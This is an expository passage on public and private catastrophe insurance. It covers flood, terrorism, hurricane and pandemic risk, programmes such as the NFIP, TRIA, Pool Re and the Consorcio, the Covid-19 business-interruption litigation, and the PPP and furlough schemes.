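Few private insurers sold flood coverage to American homeowners in the 1960s, so Congress set up the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968. It sells policies only in communities that adopt rules for building on floodplains. Lenders must require a policy for mortgaged homes in zones with at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding. Few people outside those zones buy one, and by the government's count only about 4% of American homeowners have flood insurance.

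For most of its history the programme charged too little. It discounted premiums for older houses and based the overall level of those premiums on the average annual loss in past years. After Hurricane Katrina, it gave the losses of 2005 a weight of only 1% in that average. That weight would have been right if such a year came once a century, but Hurricane Sandy caused another very large loss in 2012, and Hurricane Harvey caused another in 2017.

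In September 2017 the programme reached its Treasury borrowing limit of about $30 billion. Congress cancelled more than half of the debt, but Perazzini reports that the programme had to borrow again two months later. It owed $20.5 billion in 2020, and another loan in early 2025 raised the debt to $22.5 billion.

The theory recommends that governments borrow after a disaster, so the debt is not in itself a failure. But for the programme to work as insurance, premiums have to repay the debt. At 3% interest, repaying $22.5 billion over 30 years would cost about $1.15 billion a year, or roughly $245 for each of the programme's 4.7 million policies, on top of the cost of new floods. When Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt, taxpayers covered that amount instead of policyholders, as they do with ordinary disaster relief.

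In 2012 Congress tried to correct the prices by requiring the programme to phase out its discounts, but homeowners protested, and in 2014 Congress restored some of them. A second attempt began in October 2021, when prices started to reflect each property's own features, such as its distance from water and the cost of rebuilding it. Federal auditors estimated in 2023 that the median premium would have to rise from $689 to $1,288 a year to cover the full risk. The law limits most increases to 18% a year, so a premium that has to rise this much will take about four years to reach the full price, and one that has to quadruple will take nine.

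Cheap flood insurance may also have drawn people to dangerous places. In 1982 Congress withdrew federal flood insurance from certain undeveloped stretches of coast, along with other subsidies, including money for roads and other public works. *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation* (Hannah Druckenmiller and colleagues, 2024) found that this made development there about 80% less dense and reduced flood damage. The loss of insurance may not explain the whole difference, because the other subsidies ended too.

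### A payout under the American terrorism programme

In 2002 the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act required American insurers to offer businesses the terrorism cover they had withdrawn after September 11. In return, the Treasury promised to pay part of their losses from a large attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise. The government would recover its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies.

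The Treasury can pay only if it has certified the attack and the year's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million. It can certify an attack only if the losses exceed $5 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the programme. The Treasury then pays 80% of that insurer's remaining losses. The table applies these rules to an attack that costs three insurers $10 billion, with amounts in billions of dollars.

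| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year's premiums | 20 | 5 | 8 | 33 |
| Loss from the attack | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Deductible | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | |
| Treasury pays | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Insurer pays | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 6.8 |

Insurers A and B receive the same amount although A lost twice as much. The deductible rises with premiums, so an insurer that sells the same cover more cheaply starts receiving federal money at a lower level of losses. This rule may therefore help cheap insurers drive out careful ones.

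The Treasury would then have to collect 140% of its $3.2 billion, or about $4.5 billion, so for an attack of this size the government is in effect a lender. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the premiums in the programme as $327 billion for 2025, so the surcharge would come to 1.4% of one year's premiums. Even businesses that had declined terrorism cover would pay it.

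Taxpayers bear a real risk only when an attack is much larger. In 2026 the Treasury must recover its money only to the extent that insurers' own payments fall short of $58.7 billion. If an attack cost $90 billion, and insurers paid $50 billion and the Treasury $40 billion, the shortfall would be $8.7 billion. The Treasury would have to collect 140% of that, about $12.2 billion, and could choose whether to collect more.

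Once insured losses exceed $100 billion, the Treasury pays nothing further, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles. The insured businesses bear the rest. In the nuclear attack that Buffett imagined, with $1 trillion of damage, the programme would leave at least 90% uncovered. Many policies also exclude nuclear attacks, though workers' compensation, the insurance for injured employees, cannot. The programme therefore offers limited protection against the most extreme losses, where the argument for a state insurer is strongest.

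The Federal Insurance Office asked larger insurers what they would lose in a hypothetical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The estimated losses total $14.6 billion, nearly 90% of it from cyber losses. The insurers would pay $5.6 billion themselves, private reinsurers $4.1 billion and the Treasury $4.8 billion. Almost half of the Treasury's money would go to captives, which are insurers that companies own to cover themselves, although captives collect only about 5% of the premiums. In a hypothetical attack on Newark, New Jersey, captives would receive 98% of the Treasury's money. Captives collect little in premiums relative to the losses they could suffer, and because deductibles are based on premiums, their deductibles are relatively small as well.

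Between about 60% and nearly 80% of businesses have terrorism cover, depending on the measure, and the share has fallen slightly in recent years. Insurers that charge for the cover typically ask for less than 3% of the total premium, and about 31% include it for free, as the entire industry did before 2001. These low prices may mean that insurers are neglecting the risk again, but insurers may instead have raised their general prices without listing terrorism separately, and the federal promise has made the cover cheaper to provide.

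Congress has gradually moved more of the risk to insurers. GAO, its audit office, found in 2020 that the market had remained stable as this happened, which suggests that private firms could carry more than Congress assumed in 2002. But the Treasury has never certified an attack, so the programme remains untested. If attacks large enough to trigger it had a 3% chance each year, 24 years without one would still be about as likely as not. The lack of payouts is therefore poor evidence for the claim, often made by insurers' trade groups, that the programme costs taxpayers almost nothing.

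Some insurers rely on the programme so much that they make terrorism cover conditional on it. The Federal Insurance Office quotes a business coalition whose members have received policies with "springing exclusions", which cancel that cover if the law expires. The programme lapsed for 12 days at the start of 2015, but that was too short to show how the market would work without it.

The federal terrorism insurance programme was supposed to last three years, and it now expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own extension without opposition on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), but the two chambers still had to settle their differences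 over thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House committee's version would raise the smallest loss that the Treasury can certify from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. Congress has backed private insurance of nuclear accidents for much longer, under the Price-Anderson Act. In 2020, some members proposed a similar programme for pandemics, modelled on the one for terrorism.

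### Florida's fund and its insurer of last resort

Florida set up its Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993, the year after Hurricane Andrew. Every home insurer in the state must buy reinsurance from it. The fund can charge less than private reinsurers because it needs no profit and pays no federal tax on the money it saves. The tax exemption removes one of the obstacles that Jaffee and Russell described. If a storm exhausts the fund's savings, the fund can issue bonds and repay them through a surcharge on most of the state's insurance policies, including car insurance. Floridians paid these surcharges until the end of 2014 for the storms of 2004 and 2005.

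Economists who favour a state reinsurer usually want it to cover losses too large for private firms. Florida's fund instead covers a middle layer, up to a fixed limit of about $17 billion a year, so insurers still need private reinsurance for the worst storms. Hurricane risk is also hard to spread within a single state, because the drivers who would repay the bonds live in the same economy as the homeowners, and a large storm could reduce their incomes just when the surcharge begins.

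Citizens, which Florida created in 2002, sells policies to people who cannot find private cover at an acceptable price, and at times it has been the state's largest home insurer. State politicians froze its rates from 2007 to 2009 and have limited the yearly increases ever since. It had almost 1.5 million policies in 2012 but fewer than 450,000 in 2019, after private companies had taken over many of them. By 2023 several of those companies had failed, and Citizens again had more than 1.4 million policies.

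If Citizens runs short of money after a storm, it can also add surcharges to policies sold by other insurers. A careful private insurer in Florida therefore competes with thinly capitalised companies and with a public one that can charge its competitors' customers for part of its own losses.

### Pool Re, CCR and the Consorcio

In 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain. The next year, insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer whose members, unlike American insurers, have paid for protection in advance. Pool Re has built up billions of pounds in reserves. It also pays the Treasury for an unlimited guarantee and would have to repay anything it drew. It has paid more than £600 million in claims without drawing on the guarantee, but most of those claims came from IRA bombings in the 1990s, and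 no later attack has come close to exhausting the reserves.

France and Spain have largely solved the problem of low take-up. Since 1982, every French property policy has had to include cover for natural disasters, with a surcharge that is the same percentage for everyone. The government raised the surcharge from 12% to 20% of the property premium in 2025, after years of rising claims, many for houses cracked by drying clay soil. Insurers can pass half the risk to CCR, a state-owned reinsurer with an unlimited government guarantee.

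Spain's Consorcio covers floods, earthquakes and terrorism directly. The owner of a home insured for €200,000 pays it about €15 a year, whether the home is on a hill or beside a river. If the home by the river has a 1% yearly chance of a flood that does €50,000 of damage, the expected loss is €500 a year, more than 30 times what the owner pays. Buyers can't tell from flat rates like this where it is safe to build.

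Perazzini objects that flat rates make some households subsidise others and fail to create reserves that match the risk. The first objection clearly applies to Spain, but the second is less convincing there. When floods killed more than 200 people around Valencia in October 2024, the Consorcio faced more than €3 billion of claims and could pay them from reserves it had built by collecting a little from nearly everyone for decades. The American flood programme tries harder to match prices to risk, but it has few customers and owes the Treasury billions.

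Low prices for public insurance can also drive out private insurers that are willing to sell cover. Governments that charge a flat rate have to prevent dangerous building in some other way, and Perazzini finds that building codes and discounts for stronger houses have had mixed results. Owners often decide that strengthening a house is not worth the cost, though countries with stricter requirements have got more owners to do it.

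### Whether governments look further ahead

A government that can pay for a catastrophe may still neglect to prepare for one. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness, such as strengthening buildings before an earthquake, had no visible effect on the vote. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief in this period and about $0.2 billion a year on preparedness.

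Healy and Malhotra also compared later damage in places that had received more or less money for preparedness, and estimated that each $1 saved about $15. A few huge disasters can sway such an estimate, and places that apply for these grants may be more careful in other ways. The National Institute of Building Sciences, which modelled the effects of individual projects, later estimated that federal grants saved about $6 for every $1. Even at the lower estimate, the government was passing up very good investments.

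Later studies have mostly confirmed that relief wins votes. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that Germany's response to the Elbe flood of 2002 raised the governing party's vote by 7 percentage points in the affected areas. A quarter of that gain remained in 2005 and none in 2009. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that American voters punish presidents somewhat for bad weather and much more for refusing a governor's request for aid. A president who refused relief to discourage charity hazard would lose votes at the next election.

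Voters may have a sensible reason for ignoring preparedness. In a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, rational voters can prefer relief to prevention because they can see that relief is needed but cannot tell whether a prevention project is necessary or merely benefits a politician's friends. Customers of a careful insurer have much the same problem, since they cannot see what the extra premium buys.

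None of these studies compares governments with firms facing the same risk, so they cannot show which judges tail risk better. They do weaken the assumption that the state is free of the pressures that lead private firms to neglect tail risk. The flood programme's treatment of 2005 suggests that public officials can also give too little weight to a disaster that has already happened. The state's ability to borrow is a safer argument for public insurance than its foresight.

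### Record capital and uninsured losses

Reinsurance was plentiful in 2026, which suggests that a lack of private money was not the main reason catastrophes went uninsured. Reinsurers' capital reached a record $785 billion, yet 57.8% of the world's catastrophe losses from 2015 to 2025 were uninsured, according to Moody's figures in Beinsure's *Catastrophe insurance gap persists as reinsurance capacity grows* (2026). Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) reported that buyers could expect one of their best markets in a decade in January 2027.

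Much of the problem seems to be low demand. About 84% of American earthquake exposure is uninsured (Rodriguez, 2026, *Record reinsurance capital fails to close US catastrophe coverage gaps*). Californians have been able to buy earthquake insurance from a publicly run authority since 1996, but most still go without. A public seller does not help much if homeowners think the premium is too high or the danger too remote. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that the gap between the protection people need and the protection they have grew to $424 billion in 2025. But it also finds that cover is growing broadly in line with risk (Evans, 2026, *Insurance cover growing broadly in line with increasing natural catastrophe risk*), which is evidence against a general retreat by insurers.

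Capital could still run short in an extreme year. *A one-in-200-year US disaster could create a $700 billion protection gap* (Recamara, 2026) reports Moody's estimate that a disaster of a size expected in the United States once in 200 years would leave about $700 billion uninsured. *再保險資本創歷史新高 美國巨災保障缺口仍高達數千億美元* (吳, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the analysis, reports that insured losses would exceed $400 billion and total losses to insurable property $1.1 trillion. Reinsurers could probably pay their share of the insured losses, though their capital also has to support all their other business. Private capital would not be enough if every American owner had full insurance, because the loss would then be larger than all the reinsurance capital in the world.

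### A federal reinsurer for homes

In March 2026, Benjamin Collier, Benjamin Keys and Philip Mulder proposed a federal reinsurer called US Re. The Hamilton Project's *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* notes that homeowners' premiums rose 28% faster than inflation between 2017 and 2024, partly because reinsurance became more expensive. US Re would sell cover against only the most extreme weather to insurers and other reinsurers. Its prices would include expected losses and expenses, and it would save money because the government can borrow cheaply. If US Re cut the careful insurer's capital cost in the earlier example from 5 to 1, the price would fall from 6 to 2. Part of that saving may be a hidden subsidy, though, because taxpayers would bear the risk without being paid for it.

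The history of the flood programme and of Citizens suggests that elected officials would also find it hard not to interfere with US Re's prices. The proposal tries to prevent this by giving US Re political independence in setting them. That would help, but Congress could remove this independence with an ordinary law, much as it restored flood discounts two years after deciding to abolish them.

Reinsurance prices have fallen since 2024, which makes the proposal look less urgent, and a federal seller could now take business from private firms that want it. But Collier and colleagues are also concerned about price swings, and a year of low prices does not rule those out, since prices usually jump after a large catastrophe. US Re would do little for the largest uninsured losses, because ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods and earthquakes. Moody's estimates that a once-in-a-century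 flood could leave $375 billion of American losses uninsured (Willard 2026, *Moody's warns that US could face $375bn uninsured flood losses*).

The proposal could also change which insurers survive. Florida's weakly capitalised companies rely much more on reinsurance than traditional insurers do, so they would gain more from cheap federal cover. Their customers would be more likely to have their claims paid after a hurricane, because US Re would certainly pay its share. But companies with very little capital would find it even easier to undercut careful ones, unless US Re refused to sell to them.

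## Covid-19 and private pandemic insurance

Before 2020, most business insurance did not cover pandemics, just as most American home insurance does not cover floods or earthquakes. When Covid-19 closed much of the world economy, few businesses were insured against the loss of income. But a few insurers and investors had offered pandemic cover beforehand, so we can check whether the market lacked sellers or buyers.

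### Pandemic cover before 2020

In May 2018 the insurance broker Marsh launched PathogenRX, a policy to replace income a business lost during an epidemic. The reinsurer Munich Re carried the risk, and the company Metabiota modelled it. According to Insurance Journal's *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018), buyers could tailor the policy to particular diseases, places or parts of the year. The cover was parametric, meaning that payment depended on a measurement the buyer and insurer had agreed on beforehand, such as the number of deaths or an alert from a health authority.

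Marsh offered the policy to hotels, casinos and sports businesses, which lose most of their income when people stay at home, but almost nobody bought it. Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020) reports no buyers, while *Public-Private Solutions to Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, 2021) mentions one, an American health care provider. Munich Re was willing to sell, so demand was lacking, at least at the price it asked. Supply would also have run short if the policy had been popular. A Marsh executive told Insurance Journal that Munich Re could sell only so much before pandemic risk took up its whole balance sheet.

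The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis championships, was one of the few willing buyers. It had insured against pandemics every year since the SARS outbreak of 2003, paying about £1.5 million a year, or £25.5 million in total, according to Insurance Times. When it cancelled the 2020 tournament, its turnover fell by £288 million and its insurers paid £174 million (SportBusiness' *Pandemic insurance payment of £174m offsets £288m decline in Wimbledon turnover*).

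The club's insurers seem to have charged very little. The yearly premium was about 0.9% of the eventual payout, which would cover expected claims only if such a cancellation happened at most once in about 116 years. After the loss, sellers stopped offering pandemic cover, and the club could not get it for 2021, as EssentiallySports' *British Tennis' Finances Not Impacted By Wimbledon Championships' Cancelation* reports.

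The World Bank found investors for its pandemic bonds, but donors had to subsidise the bonds. The bonds and some related contracts ran for three years from July 2017 and promised up to $425 million to the world's poorest countries after a severe outbreak. Investors earned as much as 11.5% a year and would lose some or all of their money if the bonds paid out. A payout depended on the number of cases and deaths, how fast and how far the disease was spreading, and how long the outbreak had lasted. At least 12 weeks had to pass and at least 20 people had to die in a second country before the bonds would pay. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but very few outside the country, so the bonds paid nothing for it.

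For Covid-19 the bonds paid close to $200 million to 64 countries. The payout was confirmed only in mid-April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. *Securitizing Pandemic Risk Insurance* (2022) reports criticism that this was too little and too late. But a faster trigger would have cost more, because it would also have paid for outbreaks that soon died out. The same paper points out that the donors' subsidies make the bonds a poor test of whether a market for such cover exists.

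### Life insurers and business interruption insurers

Life insurers had prepared for a pandemic. They rarely exclude deaths from disease and have long records of past epidemics. *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard scenario with 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 people. In the United States, that would mean about 500,000 deaths and would cost life insurers $15 billion, or 3% of their capital. A repeat of the 1918 influenza would cost them about 25% of their capital.

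The American death toll from Covid-19 passed 500,000 in early 2021 and kept rising, but *Vaccinating insurers against pandemics*, a review of capital rules, reports that insurers in general had no significant solvency trouble from the deaths. Insurers were lucky that Covid-19 killed mainly older people, many of whom no longer had large life policies. Some insurers also sell annuities, which stop paying when the holder dies. A disease that killed mostly young adults would strain insurers more.

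Business interruption insurance replaces income that a business loses while it cannot operate. The standard policy pays only if physical damage, such as a fire, forces the business to close. After SARS and later outbreaks, insurers also added clauses excluding losses from viruses. Hartwig (2021) told the US Senate in *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk* that the vast majority of these policies had a virus exclusion before Covid-19, and that insurers had charged nothing for the risk.

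Schanz and colleagues estimate that insurers worldwide collect about $30 billion a year in premiums for business interruption cover, while the world economy lost about $4.5 trillion of output in 2020. Covering that loss would take 150 years of premiums. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because lost output is not the same as insurable income, and premiums would have been higher if policies had covered pandemics. The Geneva Association, which published the estimate and is made up of insurance chief executives, also had an interest in showing that insurers could not pay. But the world's property and casualty insurers had only about $1.6 trillion of capital, and they also needed it for fires, storms and car accidents.

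### The court cases

Many businesses claimed on their policies anyway. Thousands sued their insurers in the United States, and Hartwig reported in 2021 that courts had overwhelmingly rejected their arguments because the virus had not physically damaged their property. An insurer could therefore win even without a virus exclusion. Oceana Grill, a New Orleans restaurant whose Lloyd's of London policy had no such exclusion, was among the first to sue. It won in a state appeals court but lost in the Louisiana Supreme Court in 2023. A few businesses have won, including a group of restaurants in North Carolina's highest court in December 2024.

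British insurers fared worse. Most of their policies also required physical damage, but some covered closures caused by an infectious disease within a specified distance, often 25 miles. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case against eight companies, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled largely against them. The insurers had argued that local cases had not caused the loss, because the government would have closed the whole country even without them. The court held that every case in the country had contributed equally to the government's decision, so one case within the specified distance was enough for a claim.

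Clauses like these make sense for local outbreaks, such as Legionnaires' disease in a hotel, which close a few businesses at a time, but the wording also covered a disease that closed all of them at once. These insurers had sold pandemic cover without charging for it, much as the industry had sold terrorism cover before 2001.

### Why pandemic cover is expensive

Hartwig, Niehaus and Qiu (2020) calculated how much capital a pool would need to have a 99% chance of paying all its claims in a year. Schanz and colleagues report the results, which the table gives as a percentage of expected claims. The last column shows how much this capital would add to the price if it cost 5% a year, as in the earlier example of the careful insurer.

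| Losses in the pool | Capital needed | Added to the price |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with little uncertainty about their size | 55% | 3% |
| Independent, with uncertain size | 170% | 9% |
| Large or small for everyone together | 750% | 38% |
| Also likely to strike everyone at once, as in a pandemic | 950% | 48% |
| Natural catastrophes that strike one of 20 groups at a time | 220% | 11% |

By this calculation, pandemic cover would cost only about a third more than natural catastrophe cover with the same expected claims. Many businesses could afford that, but it would be harder to find enough capital to insure them all.

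Lutz Wilhelmy of the reinsurer Swiss Re arrived at a much higher price, in a calculation that Schanz and colleagues also include. He assumed that a pandemic happens once in 33 years and that the insurer then pays the full amount of cover. For each $100 of cover, a buyer would pay about $12 a year:

- $3 for expected claims
- $2 for the cost of holding capital
- $7 because investors would lose their money during a recession, when their other investments were also doing badly

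Over 33 years, a buyer would pay almost $400 for an average payout of $100. At this price, the cover that Wimbledon bought for £1.5 million a year would have cost about £21 million. The largest component of the price is also the least certain, because Wilhelmy estimated it from the prices of corporate bonds with a similar chance of default.

In *Insuring the Uninsurable*, Schwarcz (2022) proposes raising money for pandemic insurance through catastrophe bonds, since financial markets have far more capital than insurers. The bonds would ease the shortage of capital, but pandemics, unlike hurricanes, hurt investors' other assets, so bond investors would also want the extra $7.

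Gründl, Guxha and colleagues (2021), in *Insurability of pandemic risks*, state the condition for a private market to exist. The lowest price that an insurer would accept has to be below the highest price that a customer would pay. Both prices include the expected loss, so the condition comes down to

insurer's charge for risk + taxes and other costs < customer's value of avoiding the risk

Insurers charge more if claims arrive together, coincide with other insurance losses or come when share prices fall. A customer whose other income would also fall in a pandemic should be willing to pay more for cover, so correlation raises both the insurer's price and the customer's willingness to pay. Expected government aid and doubts about whether the insurer would pay claims reduce only the customer's willingness to pay.

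Gründl and colleagues estimated what an insurer would charge for a policy that pays a worker $2,000 a month for a year after a pandemic begins. With a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic, expected claims are $240 a year. They estimated the possible losses from American data on infections, jobs and small businesses in 2020, and the price from what insurers charged for natural catastrophe risk between 2001 and 2010. The markup over expected claims would be among the highest 20% in the catastrophe market. Some customers already pay markups that large, so the price alone would not rule out a market. But the estimated markup is probably too low, because it is based on natural catastrophes, which do not strike the whole country at once.

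Spreading the losses over 50 years would halve the average loss in the worst cases, though it would still be much larger than for natural catastrophes. Competition makes it hard for private insurers to spread losses this way. An insurer still paying off the last pandemic would have to charge more than a new company with no such debt, and customers could switch. Gründl and colleagues therefore consider a mandatory reinsurance scheme for participating insurers, backed by a long-lived institution such as a government.

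Private insurers can still sell cover with tight limits. In February 2020, twelve insurers in the Chinese province of Hainan began to share the risk of a policy that paid each insured company at most 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for losses from quarantines and closures. The policy lasted six months, and the local government subsidised it.

### Whether competition explains the missing cover

Nearly all insurers in the United States excluded viruses from their cover, and for years they competed with one another while leaving this tail risk with their customers. An insurer lost nothing by adding the exclusion, because its rivals had added it too. If competition worked against good modelling of pandemics, careless insurers should have sold cheap pandemic cover and taken customers from careful ones.

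PathogenRX does not support the claim either. Munich Re charged for a risk that Metabiota had modelled, and potential customers went without cover. They did not buy it from a cheaper rival.

The British disease clauses fit the competition explanation somewhat better, since insurers included pandemic cover without charging for it. Wimbledon's policy might also fit, if its low price was a mistake. But there is no sign that more careful insurers lost business, and the test case involved established insurers, unlike the thinly capitalised ones in Florida. They more likely failed to notice what their own wording covered.

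Competition may have mattered more among the customers than among the insurers. At Wilhelmy's price, a hotel with $10 million of pandemic cover would pay $1.2 million a year. A rival without cover could use that money to lower its room rates, and would have a 74% chance of going a decade without a pandemic. If the government then rescued uninsured businesses, as many governments did in 2020, the insured hotel would have gained much less from its policy. Schwarcz argues that firms go without cover partly because they expect a rescue. This applies the first step of the two-step argument to the insured instead of the insurers. Too few businesses bought cover to check whether it put them at a disadvantage.

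### Proposals for a public backstop

In May 2020 Carolyn Maloney, a member of the House of Representatives, proposed the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act (PRIA), which copied much of the American terrorism programme. Insurers that joined would have to offer cover for income lost in a public health emergency, but businesses could decline it. Each insurer would first pay a deductible of 5% of its yearly premiums, and the government would pay 95% of the remaining claims. An insurer with $10 billion of premiums and $20 billion of claims would pay about $1.5 billion, compared with $5.6 billion under the terrorism programme's terms.

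PRIA would have capped total payments at $750 billion a year. Hartwig estimated that American businesses may have lost up to $1 trillion of income a month at the height of the pandemic. If all of them had been fully insured, the money could have run out in little more than three weeks. Many would have declined the cover, which would have made the money last longer but left more businesses unprotected.

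Richter and Wilson (2020) object in *Covid-19* that a government might keep businesses closed for longer if insurers were paying. Under PRIA, the federal government would have paid 95% of most claims, so it would have had little to gain from longer closures. But state governors ordered most of the closures, and PRIA would have let them pass much of the cost to federal taxpayers.

A backstop also has to define which losses it covers. Schanz and colleagues attribute the economic damage almost entirely to government decisions. Hartwig, however, cites research by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, who found that legal restrictions explained only a small part of the fall in customer visits because most customers stayed away by choice. If they are right, a policy that pays only after an official closure would leave much of the damage uncovered. But covering every lost sale would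 come close to insuring against recessions.

Insurers put forward two main alternatives.

| Proposal | What businesses would receive | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| PRIA | Lost income, as their policy defines it | Insurers pay the deductible and 5% of the rest, the government 95%, up to $750 billion |
| Business Continuity Protection Program | Up to 80% of payroll and other operating costs, for up to three months | The government pays everything |
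| Chubb's plan for small businesses | A fixed sum based on payroll | Insurers pay $15 billion, rising to $30 billion over 20 years, and the government pays the rest of $750 billion |

Insurers' and agents' trade groups made the second proposal, under which insurers would provide services but bear none of the loss. *Framework for Evaluating the Role of Insurance in Managing Risk of Future Pandemics* (Kunreuther and Schupp 2021) distinguishes such schemes from those in which insurers also bear some of the loss. The trade groups' proposal would remove the temptation that worries Richter and Wilson, but insurers would also lose nothing if they did their job badly.

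Chubb, a large American insurer, wanted small businesses that turned down the cover to lose their right to federal aid in a pandemic. This would discourage charity hazard if owners believed the government would withhold the aid, but the Samaritan's dilemma gives them reason to doubt that it would.

Maloney introduced PRIA again in 2021, but neither chamber of Congress voted on it. A French plan for compulsory cover also stalled. French insurers had offered €2 billion of capacity, but the government opposed making businesses buy the cover.

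### Pandemic cover since 2020

Pandemic cover almost disappeared after Covid-19, according to *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics*, which describes such losses as hard but not impossible to insure. The broker Marsh was still offering its pandemic policy in 2021 (*PathogenRX*, 2021). Recent products are mostly parametric. In February 2026, Insurance Journal reported that Munich Re's syndicate at Lloyd's had started the Pandemic Consortium, a group whose policies can pay out based on three measurements, including a WHO report. In November 2026, Munich Re and the broker Aon launched parametric pandemic reinsurance for clients in Indonesia and the Philippines (Willard, 2026, *Aon and Munich Re launch parametric pandemic solution*).

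Parametric cover avoids most of the court disputes that followed 2020, since nobody has to decide whether a virus counts as physical damage. It also pays faster. The drawback is "basis risk", the chance that the measurement does not match the buyer's loss. A hotel might lose its guests weeks before deaths reach the agreed number, and it would receive nothing if deaths never reached that number. Claims can also still arrive together, so insurers have to limit how much parametric cover they sell.

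Insurers and their customers may also disagree about how often pandemics happen. Metabiota and another modelling firm, Airfinity, put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 within ten years at almost one in three, or about 4% a year. Gründl and colleagues started from 1% a year, and firms that model pandemics for insurers have some interest in a high figure. At 4%, expected claims alone would cost $4 a year for each $100 of cover, more than four times the rate Wimbledon paid. A hotel owner who believed the 1% figure would think this far too expensive, even before the insurer added a charge for its capital.

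## Covid-19 and governments as insurers

Hardly any private pandemic insurance was in force in 2020, so governments replaced much of the income that businesses and workers lost that year. They also ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Their record is much worse on stockpiles, laboratories and emergency plans, which had been their responsibility for decades.

### Loans and wages

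The largest American scheme for businesses was the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which Congress created on March 27, 2020. Most firms with fewer than 500 employees could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs. The government forgave the loan if a firm spent most of it on wages and kept its staff. Banks handled the applications and lent $510 billion in 2020, mostly in April and May. The firms that took loans accounted for 94% of small-business employment.

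In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) used payroll records to estimate how many jobs the loans saved. They compared firms just below the 500-employee limit with firms just above it. Employment fell equally in both groups until the loans began. A month later the smaller firms had lost about 4% less of their employment, but by September the difference had disappeared. Because this comparison covers only firms near the limit, they also compared small firms that got loans early with those that got them later. Five weeks after a loan, employment at firms with fewer than 50 workers was about 12% higher than it would have been without the loan.

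The first method implies that the loans preserved 1.98 million job-years (one job for one year), and the two together imply about 3.0 million. Therefore

$510 billion / 1.98 million = $258,000 per job-year

$510 billion / 3.0 million = about $170,000 per job-year

The jobs saved paid an average of about $58,200 a year in wages and benefits. Only 23% to 34% of the money therefore went to workers who would have lost their jobs. The rest went to business owners and their landlords, suppliers and lenders. The table compares the programme with the two other large federal schemes, using Autor and colleagues' estimates of who received the money and the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of the effect on national income.

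| Scheme | Share to the poorest fifth of households | Share to the richest fifth | Added to national income per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP loans in 2020 | 3% | 72% | $0.36 |
| Unemployment benefits | 32% | just over 25% | $0.67 |
| Stimulus cheques | about the same as each of the next three fifths | much less than the other fifths | $0.60 |

Cost per job is a harsh test of an insurance payment. A fire insurer pays a shopkeeper for what she lost, whether or not she would have kept her staff without the money. But the PPP also matched payments to losses very poorly, a problem known in parametric insurance as basis risk. The size of a loan depended on payroll, and to qualify a firm only had to state that the pandemic had substantially affected it. Firms that were hit lightly took loans at almost the same rate as firms that were hit badly.

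Congress tried to correct this in 2021 by limiting second loans to firms that had lost revenue. These loans went more to the states that had lost the most jobs, but Autor and colleagues found no effect on employment, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way. They think Congress was right to put speed first.

The speed of the lending also made fraud easier. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the PPP, estimated that $64 billion of the loans, about 8% of the total, were potentially fraudulent. The agency itself thought the figure was much too high.

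Britain's furlough scheme matched payments to losses more closely. It paid employers 80% of the wages of staff who were not working, up to £2,500 a month. The government announced it on March 20, 2020 and opened it for claims a month later. By the time it closed in September 2021, it had cost about £70 billion and supported 11.7 million jobs, or roughly £6,000 a job. The tax authority later estimated that fraud and error accounted for about 5% of the money.

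That £6,000 is not comparable with the American cost per job-year, because it covers jobs that would have survived anyway. The two countries' unemployment rates are not comparable either, because British statisticians counted furloughed staff as employed, while American statisticians counted most people on temporary layoff as unemployed. The American rate reached almost 15%, and the British rate only about 5%.

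Britain could run the scheme because employers already reported wages to the tax authority every time they paid their staff. But people who weren't in those records, such as those who had just changed jobs, could miss out. The United States had no national system of this kind. Twenty-six states had schemes that topped up the pay of workers on shorter hours, but few employers used them.

### What a prearranged scheme would have changed

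Neither government had charged firms a premium for this protection or asked them to do anything to earn it. The premium need not have been large. An American firm with a yearly payroll of $1 million could borrow about $192,000 under the PPP. If such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected cost of providing that money is about $1,900 a year, or 0.19% of payroll. Some modelling firms estimate the chance at 4%, which raises the expected cost to about $7,700 a year.

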